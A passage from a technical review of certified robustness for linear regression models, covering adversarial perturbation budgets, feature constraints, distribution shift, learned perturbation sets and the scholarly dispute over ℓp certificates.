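where Q is the mean squared ℓ2 size of the inputs. The theorem requires c to be below 1, which forces the prior to be narrow. It also assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance.

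The third term doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues use synthetic data with five features, a noise variance of 1/9, a prior variance of 0.01 and ‖θ₀‖₂² = 0.5. With Q = 1 and a budget of 0.1, the term is about 7.6, while a model with the true weights would have a worst-case loss of about 0.5. The term also depends on the size of the true weights, so a user would need an upper bound on that size from another source. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds may look conservative, and stress that these bounds are the first of their kind.

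They checked the bounds only on the synthetic data. On seven real datasets they compared the two posteriors directly, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 on standardised features. The robust posterior had a lower loss under attack on all seven. The improvement ranged from 0.036, for predicting the age of abalone, to 0.002, for aerofoil noise, where the standard deviation across runs was 0.008. Without an attack, the robust posterior's loss was slightly higher on five datasets and slightly lower on two.

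### Perturbations that cannot happen

All these results take the budget as given, but the worst perturbation within it may be impossible. Suppose each sensor can only report values from 0 to 1, and two of the four already read 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the sum can rise by at most 0.2 but can still fall by up to 0.4. The certificate of 0.4 is sound. The exact range is easy to compute by limiting each feature's change separately, but it depends on the input.

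Relations between features can matter much more. Suppose a model's features are two amounts and their total, with weights 5, 5 and −4. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 14, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε gives a certificate of 14ε. If software computes the total from the two amounts, the prediction equals their sum, so changing each amount by at most ε changes the prediction by at most 2ε. If three separate instruments measure the features, each with its own error of up to ε, the prediction can change by the full 14ε.

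A linear relation of this kind is easy to include in the certificate. Let η be the list of changes to the underlying quantities, and let A be the matrix that converts them into changes to the features. Then δ = Aη, and the certificate uses the norm of WA instead of the norm of W. An ellipsoidal budget based on the covariance of the inputs handles looser correlations, but only for perturbations that follow those correlations.

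The user also has to decide whether the perturbation is a measurement error or a real change. If a sensor misreads the temperature, the true target stays the same, and the prediction should barely move. If the temperature itself changes, the target may change too. For true weights θ₀, the error after a real change δ is r + (w − θ₀)·δ, so the worst-case absolute error is |r| + ε‖w − θ₀‖∗. By this measure, the zero model's sensitivity is ‖θ₀‖∗ rather than zero, and the model with the true weights is best.

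### Shifts outside the budget

Real changes in the data may be much larger than any budget that gives a useful bound. The certificate for a linear model is valid at every ε, but its bound grows in proportion to ε and soon exceeds any tolerance. If the user knows the shift δ, computing Wδ directly is better. For example, an upward drift of 0.5 in all four sensors raises the sum by exactly 2.

Stefansson and colleagues connect budgets for individual samples with distributional budgets, which partly links certificates to shifts of a whole dataset. A budget of ε for each sample covers every shift in the input distribution that moves no input by more than ε, provided the targets stay the same. Larger shifts need separate evidence. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that training on adversarial perturbations can improve accuracy under distribution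 shift, but only in certain regimes, which depend on how easily the features separate the classes and how strong the spurious correlations in the training data are.

Another approach is to learn the set of perturbations from examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a generative network that turns a clean input and a short code into a shifted input, such as an image in different conditions. The budget limits the ℓ2 norm of the code to α. Under favourable training conditions, each real shifted input is, with high probability, within a small distance β of an input the generator can produce. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark of this type, in which the generator shears images of handwritten digits. Its organisers say that such shifts are of practical interest but less studied than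 norm-bounded changes.

A certificate over the generator's outputs doesn't automatically cover the real inputs near them. For a linear model, adding one term to the bound covers these inputs too. If the generator is also linear and adds Aη to the input, the prediction changes by at most α‖WA‖ + β‖W‖, where α bounds the norm of η and β bounds the norm of the part of the shift that the generator misses. The second term is the ordinary certificate for that part.

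### The dispute over ℓp certificates

Critics have questioned the ℓp budget since the early years of research on adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of where those rules apply. According to Mangal and colleagues, who defend ℓp certificates, critics object that the budget is too weak a threat because real attackers need not stay inside a small ball, and too strong because it assumes that they can alter every part of the input at will.

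Defenders of ℓp certificates mainly reply that ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement, because a model that fails under tiny changes is unsafe whatever else an attacker can do. They also argue that nobody can define similarity of meaning precisely enough to prove anything about it. If a second model judged which inputs are similar, an attacker could fool both models at once. Finally, tools for ℓp budgets also apply to other threats. For example, researchers certify a classifier against rotations by bounding the angle instead of the pixel changes.

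The argument that robustness is a minimum requirement is strongest for images, where a tiny perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. It is weaker for a model with thousands of numerical features, where even the true weights can fail an ℓ∞ test based on perturbations that no plausible fault would produce. There, failing the test is a reason to examine the threat more closely before rejecting the model.

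Cullen and colleagues raise a different objection, about what users infer from a certificate. An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certified radius, so a certificate doesn't show that the input is clean or the prediction correct. Mangal and colleagues point out that if the attacker stayed within the budget and the altered input has a certificate, the model gives the same prediction as it would for the original. Cullen and colleagues accept this, so the disagreement is mainly about whether users can know that attackers respect the budget. For a linear model with one output, the corresponding guarantee is that the clean prediction lies within ε‖w‖∗ of the one the user sees.

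They also warn that an attacker can switch norms. This is a serious problem for networks, where each norm may need a new proof that takes a lot of computation. With a linear model that has one output, the user can quickly compute all three dual norms from the same weights and report them together.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may even help attackers by showing them where they need not search, and recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Restricting certificates does little to protect a linear model, because an attacker can recover all the weights from exact predictions on d + 1 well-chosen inputs, and then compute the worst perturbation for any budget.

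Cullen and colleagues argue that an incomplete guarantee could leave a system less secure than having none, because people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other defences. They do not measure how often this happens. Their concern is most plausible when people who rely on a certificate did not choose its budget and do not know which changes it leaves out.
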